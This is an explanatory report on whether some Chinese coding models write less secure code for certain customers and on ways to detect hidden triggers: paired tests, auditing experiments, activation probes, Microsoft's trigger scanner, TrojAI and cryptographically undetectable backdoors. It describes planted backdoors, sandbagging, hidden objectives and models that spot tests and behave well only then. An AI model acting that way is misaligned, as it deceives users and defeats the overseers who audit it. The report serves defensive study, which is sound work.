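The flaws may come from patterns in the training data and have nothing to do with politics. A language model continues a text with what is likely to come next, so a prompt that describes a setting may lead it to write the kind of code it associates with that setting. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* reports that CrowdStrike raised this possibility when it first discussed its results. Training code from a place like Tibet might have been written by less experienced programmers or already been tampered with. If American code were better on average, that would explain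 why R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients, but not why Qwen3-Coder did worse for an American agency.

There is some evidence against simple imitation. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, compared models that had seen one insecure example in the prompt with models that had seen a corrected version. The insecure example did not make flaws more common, although about 45% of the code was vulnerable anyway. An association learned over a whole training run may well have a stronger effect than one example.

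Small changes in wording can also change a model's code for no apparent reason. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made tiny changes to coding prompts for Meta's CodeLlama and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen3-Coder. They turned off the random sampling that normally makes a model's answers vary, so any difference came almost entirely from the prompt. In one case, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a program that checked where it was unpacking files. When they added a stray letter to the word "otherwise" in the prompt, the model left out the check, so unpacking a malicious archive could have written files anywhere on the machine.

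Sternfeld and colleagues tried 18 changes at each position in a prompt, and in most cases only a few of them affected security. The effect often depended on the exact change rather than on how large or meaningful it was. Western models showed the effect too, including OpenAI's gpt-oss in a supplementary test.

Hirundo tested the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder but asked for the same program every time, so its result may reflect a quirk of wording. The words "US" and "Chinese" might affect that particular program for reasons unrelated to politics, and 190 repetitions would measure the effect accurately without showing that it was political. Testing many different programs would help, because quirks should push some results up and others down. CrowdStrike used 50 tasks, so its averages are less likely to reflect such quirks.

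How well a user specifies the task has a larger effect. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that all ten models it tested wrote more vulnerable code as prompts became vaguer and less complete. Flaws in access control rose from 14% of programs with the best prompts to 50% with the worst. Vague prompts don't explain Booz Allen's result, though, because naming a customer does not make a task less clear.

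Irrelevant additions seem to matter much less on average. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) studied how surrounding code affects the security of the code a model writes. Adding up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of irrelevant code changed the results by at most 0.9 percentage points, while replacing relevant context with irrelevant code made them 3.6 to 7.7 points worse. If models treated a customer's name as irrelevant, it should have had little effect across many tasks.

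*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) is the most direct test of government wording. They gave nine coding tasks to models from Meta, Google, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, first in neutral terms and then set in one of eight industries. Two ordinary code scanners flagged flaws in 14.0% of the programs written from neutral prompts, 11.5% of those for government and 12.0% of those for defence. Both differences were in the direction of safer code, but neither was statistically significant.

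The researchers also tested online shopping and education, which have no link to national security. The rate for these was 10.5%, close to the 11.4% average for the eight industries. So the small change probably came from describing a setting, whatever the setting was.

*SecDrift* is good evidence against the idea that models in general write worse code for governments, but it could easily have missed an effect in one model. The published rates for each industry combine all the models, and the test could reliably detect only changes of about nine percentage points or more. If Alibaba's model had produced 130% more flawed programs for defence and the others had not changed, the combined rate would have risen by about three points. R1, the model in CrowdStrike's test, returned code for only 43% of the prompts. The scanners also missed real vulnerabilities. The researchers read 90 programs from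 the six tasks in which the scanners had flagged nothing, and found vulnerabilities in 24. The prompts described different industries but did not distinguish American customers from Chinese ones.

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran also found that five of the models wrote 15% to 45% more code when a prompt described an industry. The difference in length matters for Booz Allen's result if its score measures flaws per line.

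### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions, although none of the tests below is decisive by itself.

| Observation | Planted backdoor | Side effect of political training | Sensitivity to wording | Published checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset as cues build up | Usually sudden | Usually gradual | No steady pattern | Average rates only |
| Types of flaw | A few that suit the attacker | Varied | Varied, depending on the task | No full breakdown by customer |
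| Rewording the cue | Effect survives if the trigger is a context | Effect survives | Effect shrinks or reverses | None for the reported effects |
| Other governments | Only the target suffers | China's opponents suffer most | No political pattern | US and Chinese defence contractors, for one model |
| Training data | Examples that link the cue to bad code | Political examples without bad code | Nothing relevant | None |

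Both large studies address only one of the same observations, the onset of the flaws, and they agree on it. CrowdStrike says that R1 does not write insecure code every time a sensitive phrase appears, only more often in the long run. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* likewise describes its findings as average behaviour over many uses. This counts only somewhat against a planted backdoor, because deliberate triggers can also be unreliable. The models trained to favour a politician in secret did so in only about 70% of the conversations that should have triggered the behaviour. Accidental triggers, meanwhile, can be reliable. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to suppress the Hitler persona with a special instruction during training, that instruction became a trigger that worked almost every time. A better test would add signs of government work one at a time and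 measure the flaw rate at each step. Neither company has published such a test.

Finding the same flaw each time would be stronger evidence of planting, because an attacker needs to know what to look for. The two main gaps that Luria reports involve different problems. The US contractor's apps were easier to break into, and the Hong Kong group's apps leaked secrets to other users. That looks more like generally poorer work than a deliberate weakness, but two comparisons are very little evidence.

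The simplest check is to reword the description of the customer, but nobody has published such a test. CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo each used a fixed phrase for each customer. Booz Allen also used longer descriptions of the user, but changed the security instructions at the same time. A tester could describe a federal agency in 20 different ways and see whether the flaw rate rose each time. If only one phrase had an effect, the most likely explanation would be an accidental quirk. A planted trigger tied to that exact phrase would produce the same result, but it would be an odd choice for anyone who wanted to target real government work.

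R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients and its least secure for the Islamic State, which is evidence against sabotage of Americans by that model. Training R1 to respond negatively to certain groups might have produced this order, as might ordinary caution about terrorism. FDD says, without giving figures, that Western models could also show small declines when prompts mentioned the Chinese political topics. If so, part of R1's decline is not specific to Chinese models.

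For Qwen3-Coder, the comparison between American and Chinese defence contractors suggests a political cause, but no one has published results for a French or Indian contractor. Booz Allen has not released its score for a Chinese government agency, and its comparison with Russia covered only refusals.

Outsiders cannot check the training data, because the developers have not released it. Chinese regulators can demand an explanation of the data under the rules that CrowdStrike describes, so they may be better able than any American buyer to find out whether the flaw was planted. Examples that paired government work with insecure code would be close to proof of planting, but a full search that found none would not rule it out, since an inductive backdoor can come from examples that all look harmless.

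On the published evidence, a side effect of political training is the best explanation for R1, though the effect itself is not firmly established. For Qwen3-Coder, a side effect and a quirk of wording are both plausible, and Hirundo's retraining result favours the side effect. A deliberate trigger remains possible for either model, but every published result can be explained without one.

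## Searching for unknown triggers by testing behaviour

Anyone who suspects a particular cue can test it by running the model many times with and without the cue, which requires no special access. Finding a cue that nobody suspects is much harder. In published experiments, investigators have often failed even when they knew a model might have hidden behaviour.

### The paired test

In a paired test, the tester gives the model the same coding task under two prompts that differ only in the cue, such as a line saying the work is for the US Navy. The tester repeats this over many tasks, and differences in difficulty cancel out because a hard task is hard under both prompts. The tester then deletes every mention of the customer from the programs, including in comments, shuffles them, and passes them to a scorer who does not know which prompt produced each one. The tester should fix the number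 of runs in advance.

A difference in results between the two prompts shows that the added line matters. Testing other versions of the prompt can narrow down which part of the line is responsible.

| Customer in the comparison prompt | What a gap between it and the US Navy prompt would suggest |
|---|---|
| A restaurant or a football club | The effect is not just a reaction to any named customer |
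| A US civilian agency | Military work matters, not government work in general |
| The French or Indian navy | The customer's country matters |
| The US Navy, described in other words | The effect depends on the exact phrase |

Booz Allen included several controls of this kind but published few of the results.

An experiment by Lamerton and Roger shows that a test without controls can mislead. They trained models to secretly favour one politician, then ran 20 automated audits of each model in which the auditor knew exactly what to look for. The smallest trained model gave answers that looked loyal in 40% of its audits. The same model without the training gave such answers in 70%, because it tended to go along with extreme prompts. Comparing responses across politicians was more informative. In a separate set of prompts, a larger trained model showed the behaviour 18% of the time for the politician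 it was trained to favour and 4% to 8% of the time for four others.

### How many answers a test needs

CrowdStrike's two published rates for DeepSeek-R1, 19% vulnerable code with a plain prompt and 27.2% with a Tibetan customer, are a realistic example of the kind of gap a tester might look for. The standard formula for the number of answers needed under each prompt is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

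Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The terms p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂) add up to 0.154 + 0.198 = 0.352, and the squared gap is 0.082² = 0.0067, so n is about 410 answers per prompt. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers per version, enough to detect a true gap of this size about 59% of the time.

The number of answers needed grows quickly as the gap shrinks. Detecting a rise half as large, from 19% to 23.1%, takes about 1,550 answers per prompt. Testing more cues also increases the number needed. A tester who tries 20 cues and divides the 5% risk of a false alarm among them needs about 780 answers per prompt to detect the original gap.

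These figures assume that the answers are independent, so the tester should spread them over many tasks.

### What a clean result rules out

Some harmful behaviour, such as sending a user's password to a stranger, never occurs in a normal model. A tester looking for it needs no comparison group, because a single case is enough. By the rule of three, if no case appears in n independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. The rule holds because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For example, for Mada's 328 clean prompts from outside the Linux kernel, 3/n is about 0.9%.

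Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, applies the rule in reverse to calculate how many prompts a tester needs to find a trigger. If one test prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, a tester will need 1,000 prompts on average to hit it once, 2,996 for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance. If the backdoor works only 70% of the time when triggered, as with Lamerton and Roger's models, a 95% chance of seeing it work requires about 4,300 prompts.

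The rule does not help with ordinary insecure code. Models write some of it without any cue, so a few flawed programs do not show that a model has a trigger. Testers can find one only by comparing how often the flaws appear with and without a possible cue.

A clean result also covers only the kinds of prompt the tester used. Srivastava quantifies this limit by comparing a safe model with one that misbehaves only on triggered prompts. Suppose the trigger appears in one test prompt in 1,000 but in every prompt a certain contractor sends, and that the second model always misbehaves when triggered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the contractor's risk is 0 with the safe model and 1 with the other. After 100 random test prompts, any method of estimating that risk will be wrong by at least 0.23 on average for one of the two models. After 1,000 prompts, that minimum is still 0.09.

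Srivastava also proves that choosing each prompt based on earlier answers gives no advantage in the worst case, which is a trigger with no pattern. But a tester who suspects that government work sets off the trigger can go straight to government prompts, although it is then difficult to decide which ones to try.

### Why contexts are hard to search

"Government work" covers many situations. Thirty agencies, 20 kinds of system and 10 programming languages make 6,000 combinations. Testing 410 programs for each combination would take about 2.5 million programs, not counting the comparison versions. Matsuoka lists other conditions a trigger could depend on, including several turns of conversation, the tools an agent has permission to use, and a stored memory that does not exist in the test environment. Matsuoka concludes that exhaustive testing is impossible.

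How many contexts a tester can cover depends on the strength of the effect. If a backdoor made every program insecure, ten runs in each context would expose it, and testing all 6,000 contexts would take 60,000 runs, which a large company or an agency could afford. When the effect is weak, mixing many government contexts in one test saves effort only if most of them set off the behaviour. If one context in 20 raised the flaw rate from 19% to 27.2%, the average rate would rise by 0.4 percentage points, and the tester would need about 290,000 programs in total to detect it, compared with about 31,000 if the 20 contexts were tested separately.

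A trigger may also need two conditions at once. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted a political slant that appeared only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. This is the closest published experiment to a government trigger, although the behaviour did not involve code. A paired test that used ordinary programming tasks and changed only the user's stated employer would have found no difference. Haselhorst and colleagues detected the slant by examining the model's internal activity.

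Tests may also miss a backdoor because their prompts are unrealistic. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen mostly identified the customer with a single phrase, which might not activate a backdoor trained to respond to a real codebase. A tester could instead make two copies of a large project, one with a defence contractor's names, headers and paths and the other with a hospital's, and ask the model to make the same changes to both. No published test of a released model appears to have done this.

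Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that tests with artificial prompts can easily miss a trigger. Three of their models showed the planted behaviour in 56% to 65% of conversations written in roughly the style of the training examples. When an automated auditor that had been given both the trigger and the politician held its own conversations with these models, the behaviour appeared in 3 of 60.

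Capable models can also recognise that they are being tested and avoid harmful behaviour during the test. A one-line prompt followed by a textbook task, for example, looks a lot like a test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that for models that can recognise tests in this way, a lack of observed failures is no longer strong evidence of safety.

### Auditing experiments

Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in models and asked other people to look for them, to measure how well investigators can find them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to aim for high scores from the systems that grade models in training, even where those systems are mistaken, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart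 and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This is consistent with the idea that access determines whether investigators succeed, but one failed team is weak evidence.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested AI agents on the same challenge and reported that one with interpretability tools solved it 42% of the time. Another agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in other models.

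Investigators did much worse when some of the models were not hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a contest run largely by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on certain tests to hide an ability, and the other three did not sandbag but had odd habits. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one that sandbagged and wrongly flagging all three that did not.

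The investigators then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. Training on one correct example of a task restored full performance in both sandbagging models, which revealed the one they had missed. But it sometimes improved the other models too, and the final score was two out of five, slightly worse than chance. Access to the weights therefore helped mainly because the team could retrain the models, and even retraining did not settle which ones were sandbagging.

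In both the contest and the dispute over insecure code, testers see poor work and have to decide whether it is deliberate. A similar experiment on Qwen3-Coder would train a copy of the model on a few secure programs for a US defence contractor, then check whether flaws in its code fell more sharply for that customer than for others. Taylor and colleagues' results suggest that the examples would have to match the suspect task closely, because training on other kinds of test did not reveal the hidden ability.

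*AuditBench* covers far more models. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of a model from Meta, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and at the end it had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

| Tool given to the investigator | Hidden behaviour found |
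|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the target to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated auditor's conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

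The best tools all relied on prompts. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% with the easiest group of models, but helped little or not at all with the others. How a model had acquired its behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group and 22.2% with the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

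One of the 14 behaviours depended on who the user was, much as a government trigger would. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered this, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the investigator made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. From this clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The same method would be worth trying on a model suspected of having a government trigger. If the model kept inventing users who were defence contractors, testers would at least know which kind of user to test first.

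Anyone who has a model's weights can always use these methods, because they control the exact text that the model receives. Many online services allow only ordinary chat, so downloading the weights may be useful even to a tester who never examines them.

Sheshadri and colleagues' success rates are hard to carry over to a real audit. Every model in the benchmark had something to find, so investigators were never penalised for false accusations. A real auditor also could not make ten guesses and count one correct guess as success. On the other hand, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that others have since far surpassed, and a stronger one might do better. The investigator often had good evidence and failed to use it. In one case, tools for examining the model's internals pointed to programming contests, which was close to the answer, but the investigator kept asking general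 questions about puzzles.

Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models were even harder to detect. Auditors using five prompting techniques never found the loyalty when they did not know whom it favoured, even if they knew what kind of user would trigger it. When they knew which politician it favoured, no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts. An agency that suspects a government trigger but does not know what the model would do in response is in a similar position to the auditors who knew only the kind of user. However, a paired test that measured the right behaviour might have done better, because the techniques mostly tried to get the model to reveal its loyalty.

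Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate how concerning 100 randomly chosen training conversations were. In one data set, it gave seven conversations the top rating, five of which were poisoned. In the most diluted set, one of the three top-rated conversations was poisoned, which would still be enough to start an investigation. Sampling would not work on pre-training data. In the study by Souly and colleagues, poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, so a reviewer would have to read about two million documents for a 95% chance of seeing one. A monitor would have to check everything, which outsiders cannot do without the data.

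### Checking the code instead of the model

An agency can also check each program the model writes before using it, without first determining whether the model has triggers. The code comes from the agency's real work, so any trigger in that work has already affected the code. The checker therefore does not need to guess what the trigger was, as someone testing the model in advance would.

The usual ways to check code for flaws are code review, in which a person or another model reads the program, and static analysis, in which a scanner examines it without running it. Neither is reliable by itself. Booz Allen reports flaws that both methods missed but security testing found, and the scanners in *SecDrift* missed vulnerabilities that people found by reading the programs. Attacking the running program, as Hirundo did with Qwen3-Coder's apps, can reveal a missing login check that a scanner overlooks,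 but it takes longer and finds only the weaknesses that the attacker tests for.

These checks find insecure code whatever its cause, which is mostly what a user needs. They cannot show whether a trigger was responsible. An agency could compare flaw rates on its government projects with rates elsewhere, but a higher rate may only mean that government projects are harder.

*Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (Borana, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents FreqRank, a method for finding both malicious code in a model's answers and the trigger that produces it. The method is based on the assumption that a planted string will keep appearing however much the rest of the prompt changes. FreqRank inserts ten different snippets into a prompt, runs the model on each version, and collects the strings that the answers share. It keeps the ten longest and ranks them by how often they occur. If a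 developer recognises one as malicious, FreqRank gathers the prompts that produced it and ranks their shared strings in the same way to find the trigger.

Borana and colleagues tested this on nine models they had backdoored themselves. Three were based on Meta models, three were based on Google models, and three used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with hidden instructions. The malicious string was among the top five suggestions 98% of the time and came first about 69% of the time, compared with 33% when suggestions were ranked by length alone. With three altered prompts instead of ten, the top-five figure fell to 81%.

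Every prompt in the test already contained the trigger, so the 98% doesn't measure the chance of discovering a backdoor in an unfamiliar model. The harmful output was also the same fixed string each time. FreqRank would probably do well against a backdoor like Mada's, which always added the same line. It would do badly if the model wrote a different vulnerability for each program, and Borana and colleagues acknowledge that it may not detect a backdoor that leaves something out. The step that looks for the trigger has a similar limit, because two prompts can both concern military work without sharing a distinctive phrase. But FreqRank might find the trigger if it were a licence header.

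Other methods check each prompt as it arrives. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, combine the user's prompt with a harmful request that the model normally refuses. If the model stops refusing, the prompt probably contains a trigger. In tests on three models, this method gave triggered prompts a higher suspicion score than clean ones in more than 99% of random pairings, without access to the weights. But it is designed for backdoors that switch off refusals. It could miss a backdoor that only made code less secure, because the model might still refuse the harmful request.

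## Searching for triggers inside the model

A tester who sees only a model's answers has to guess which prompts to try. A tester with the model's weights can also record the numbers it computes while producing an answer and check them for signs of a backdoor. In experiments, this has worked well on fixed-token triggers. Researchers have studied context triggers, the kind that would respond to government work, much less.

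### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as its input. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with the prompt. A linear probe turns them into a single score by multiplying each number by a fixed coefficient and adding up the results. If prompts containing a trigger score high and other prompts score low, the probe can be used to flag triggered prompts.

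Researchers usually fit a probe to labelled examples of whatever they want to detect. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no such examples. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (April 2024), Anthropic got round this with two one-line texts. In both, a user asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The researchers ran both through a sleeper agent from the earlier *Sleeper Agents* experiments and recorded the activations h at the last token, in a layer about halfway through the model. They then calculated

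d = h("no" text) − h("yes" text)

and scored every new prompt x by d · h(x), which measures how far its activations lie in the direction of the "no" answer.

The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. The probe used only the prompt, so it could flag a trigger before the model wrote any insecure code. The same method worked on sleeper agents built on other models, with other triggers and a different planted behaviour.

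Anthropic checked whether the result was real, since such a crude method should not work this well. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the two groups of prompts. Random directions made poor probes on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%, seemingly because the trigger changed the sleeper agent's activations so much that many directions could detect it. In one middle layer, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. It had little effect on the activations for prompts on other subjects, where the model behaved normally with or without it. The activations therefore seemed to reflect whether the model was about to write insecure code, not just the year in the prompt.

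Anthropic warned that this strong signal could be an artefact of how it had planted the backdoors. Later work partly supports this warning. Other researchers have reported that simple probes did not carry over to models that had learned to mislead people as an unintended result of training. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, found that probes could detect backdoors in language models, but that their performance depended significantly on how the training had planted the behaviour. If the flaws in DeepSeek-R1's code are a side effect of political training, a probe that works on deliberate backdoors might miss them.

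A probe can also distinguish between two kinds of prompt without showing that anything is wrong with the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a harmless backdoor that switched their output from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. In government work, a probe that separates military code from other code may likewise show only that the model recognises the setting.

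Probes also respond only when a triggered prompt arrives, so they can't find triggers in advance. An agency would have to run the model on its own machines and score the prompts from its real work. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, and the probe is set to catch all of them but also flags 1% of ordinary prompts. The agency would get about ten false alarms for each real one. Prompts about weapons might score as "dangerous" even in a model with no trigger, which would add to the false alarms.

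### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues planted the political slant that appeared only for federal employees asking about policy, then found it with a method that doesn't require guessing the trigger. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour without learning the backdoor. They then run a much wider range of prompts through both models and look for the largest differences in activations, which show where the suspect model departs from what its ordinary behaviour would predict.

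Prompts that are close to the trigger in meaning also stand out. A defender therefore only needs to come near the right subject, which makes the method better suited to context triggers than a search for an exact string. The test used 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. The AI model that wrote the prompts was given no information about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers.

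Triggered prompts stood out in all eight backdoored models, but least in the one with the federal trigger. In that model, they scored about 7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near misses scored about 3.7 above. In two other models, triggered prompts scored more than 200 above. Haselhorst and colleagues measured how well the ten highest-scoring groups pointed to the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1. The federal model scored 0.32, compared with 0.02 for a random order and 0.74 for the easiest of the team's own backdoors. An auditor would have had a useful lead, but would still have had to work out what it meant.

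Haselhorst and colleagues also tried the method on two released Chinese models. In Qwen2.5-7B, prompts on politically sensitive Chinese subjects scored about 5 standard deviations above ordinary ones. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which is within the normal range. They stress that one cannot tell from such a difference whether anyone intended it.

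An agency could add groups of military coding prompts to the test, but nobody appears to have published results from doing so. The results would be hard to interpret, since two clean models from different developers can differ on sensitive subjects just because one refuses more often, and refusal rates on military questions vary widely. The method is also untested on reasoning models and on models with more than 9 billion parameters, and every audit requires fine-tuning a whole model.

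### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner designed to recover the trigger itself (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). The scanner requires the model's weights but no retraining and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

The scanner relies on several patterns found in backdoored models. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and these models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. A trigger also changes a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others. The trigger's tokens are influenced mostly by one another and have very little influence on the rest of the prompt, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The trigger also makes the output less random and very different from what the model would otherwise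 write.

Text that does not exactly match a trigger can also set off the backdoor. In the smallest model the team examined for this, one token of a five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response. This helps defenders, because recovering part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

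The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings, hoping that some of the output will be memorised training examples.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group. Biologists use the same kind of search to find repeated patterns in DNA.
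3. It cuts these strings into short sequences and places each one before a few ordinary prompts. Each candidate gets a score that combines the attention pattern, the randomness of the output and the departure from the model's usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten candidates that look most like triggers.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. It flags the model if a candidate makes answers to unrelated questions much more alike, or more than doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

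Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 (88%) that responded to a trigger with a fixed phrase. When it missed one, the candidate triggers it proposed had almost no effect on the model's answers, so a user would have had no hint that anything was wrong.

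The method also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. For one of the five, the string it recovered did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. With only six models tested, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

In the fixed-phrase test, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. A public model library scanning thousands of models would need a much tighter bound, because even a 1% rate would lead it to accuse dozens of innocent developers.

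The scanner requires vulnerable code to more than double. Neither CrowdStrike's Tibet figure for DeepSeek-R1 nor Hirundo's gap between two defence contractors for Qwen3-Coder comes close to that, so even the exact phrases behind these disputed results would not lead the scanner to flag either released model.

Microsoft says that the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss other kinds of trigger, including those that developers plant as a fingerprint to identify their models, and it cannot scan a model that is available only through an online service. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that they studied mainly fixed-token triggers and did not cover triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker who knew about the scanner could adapt to it. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

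A trigger such as "this is military code" would make almost every step of the search harder. The poisoned examples might share a subject without sharing any distinctive string, so the search for recurring strings could find nothing useful. The attention pattern might not appear either, because it depends on a compact group of tokens, and the signs of military work may be spread across a whole file. The leak in the first step may also be weaker. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for it in a context-triggered model of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

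The scanner would have a better chance if the attacker had used something repetitive, such as a licence header or the name of an agency. A person reading the leaked text might also notice something the string search had missed. It would be worth investigating, for example, if a general coding model repeatedly produced examples from defence projects. But a scan that finds nothing is poor evidence that a model has no government trigger.

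### TrojAI

The largest public effort to test backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It began work in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. IARPA staff, testers and research teams wrote the report (Reese and colleagues), which calls backdoors "trojans".

The programme ran as a series of competitions. For each round, a test team at NIST trained a collection of models, about half of them with backdoors, and released some for the research teams to practise on. The teams then submitted their detectors as sealed software packages. NIST ran these on models the teams had never seen, on machines cut off from the internet, so nobody could study a difficult model by hand. The standard measure in detection rounds was AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector rated a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one.

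NIST built 19,264 models. Most were image classifiers or small language tools, and NIST didn't include large language models until 2024. The first round of these had 12 practice models and 12 test models, and a later round had 11 practice models and 136 test models. The largest had about 9 billion parameters. All the text triggers were fixed words or phrases, and the early ones were too easy to find because a model given the first word would often produce the rest. The test team later made the planted behaviour subtler. For example, one model answered the user's question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for an invented product.

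In the first of these rounds, the best detectors from four teams achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.0. If six of the 12 test models had backdoors, a detector that guessed would rank them all correctly only once in 924 attempts, so these scores were not luck. The test team then tried the same four detectors on a set of 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Their performance varied widely and at worst was roughly as good as guessing.

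In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the median AUROC by less than 0.05, a much smaller drop than for large language models. The drop for large language models is based on very few examples, but it is relevant to government triggers, which might also work only some of the time.

The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models, but in large ones the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion, which Microsoft's scanner uses, works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It was arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, but it takes much more computing. Detectors of both kinds tended to overfit to one round of a competition and do worse on other kinds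 of model.

False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models can develop what Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". An image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. The accidental triggers that Dubiński and colleagues produced in language models are similar. Detecting one would reveal a real behaviour but would not be evidence of sabotage.

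Reese and colleagues also report that tests of models from public libraries found no coordinated attack on widely deployed AI systems. They caution that this does not guarantee safety. The result is weak evidence about triggers tied to government use in particular, because the programme developed its text detectors using fixed phrases and modestly sized models. The report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete" for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

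The report recommends that organisations using AI in critical systems have a dedicated team or certification body test models before deployment. It also advises them to check where models and data come from, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor deployed models for unusual behaviour. It lists areas that TrojAI did not cover or covered only partly, including agents, reasoning models and models with more than 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model almost 100 times that size.

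### What cryptography rules out

Some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their theorems concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and the guarantees differ depending on what the defender can see.

An attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from a defender who can only send inputs and read outputs. The method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model, which then gives the answer the attacker wants when an input carries a valid signature and otherwise behaves exactly as before. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ.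 The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which is equivalent to assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A defender who had the weights might still notice the added check.

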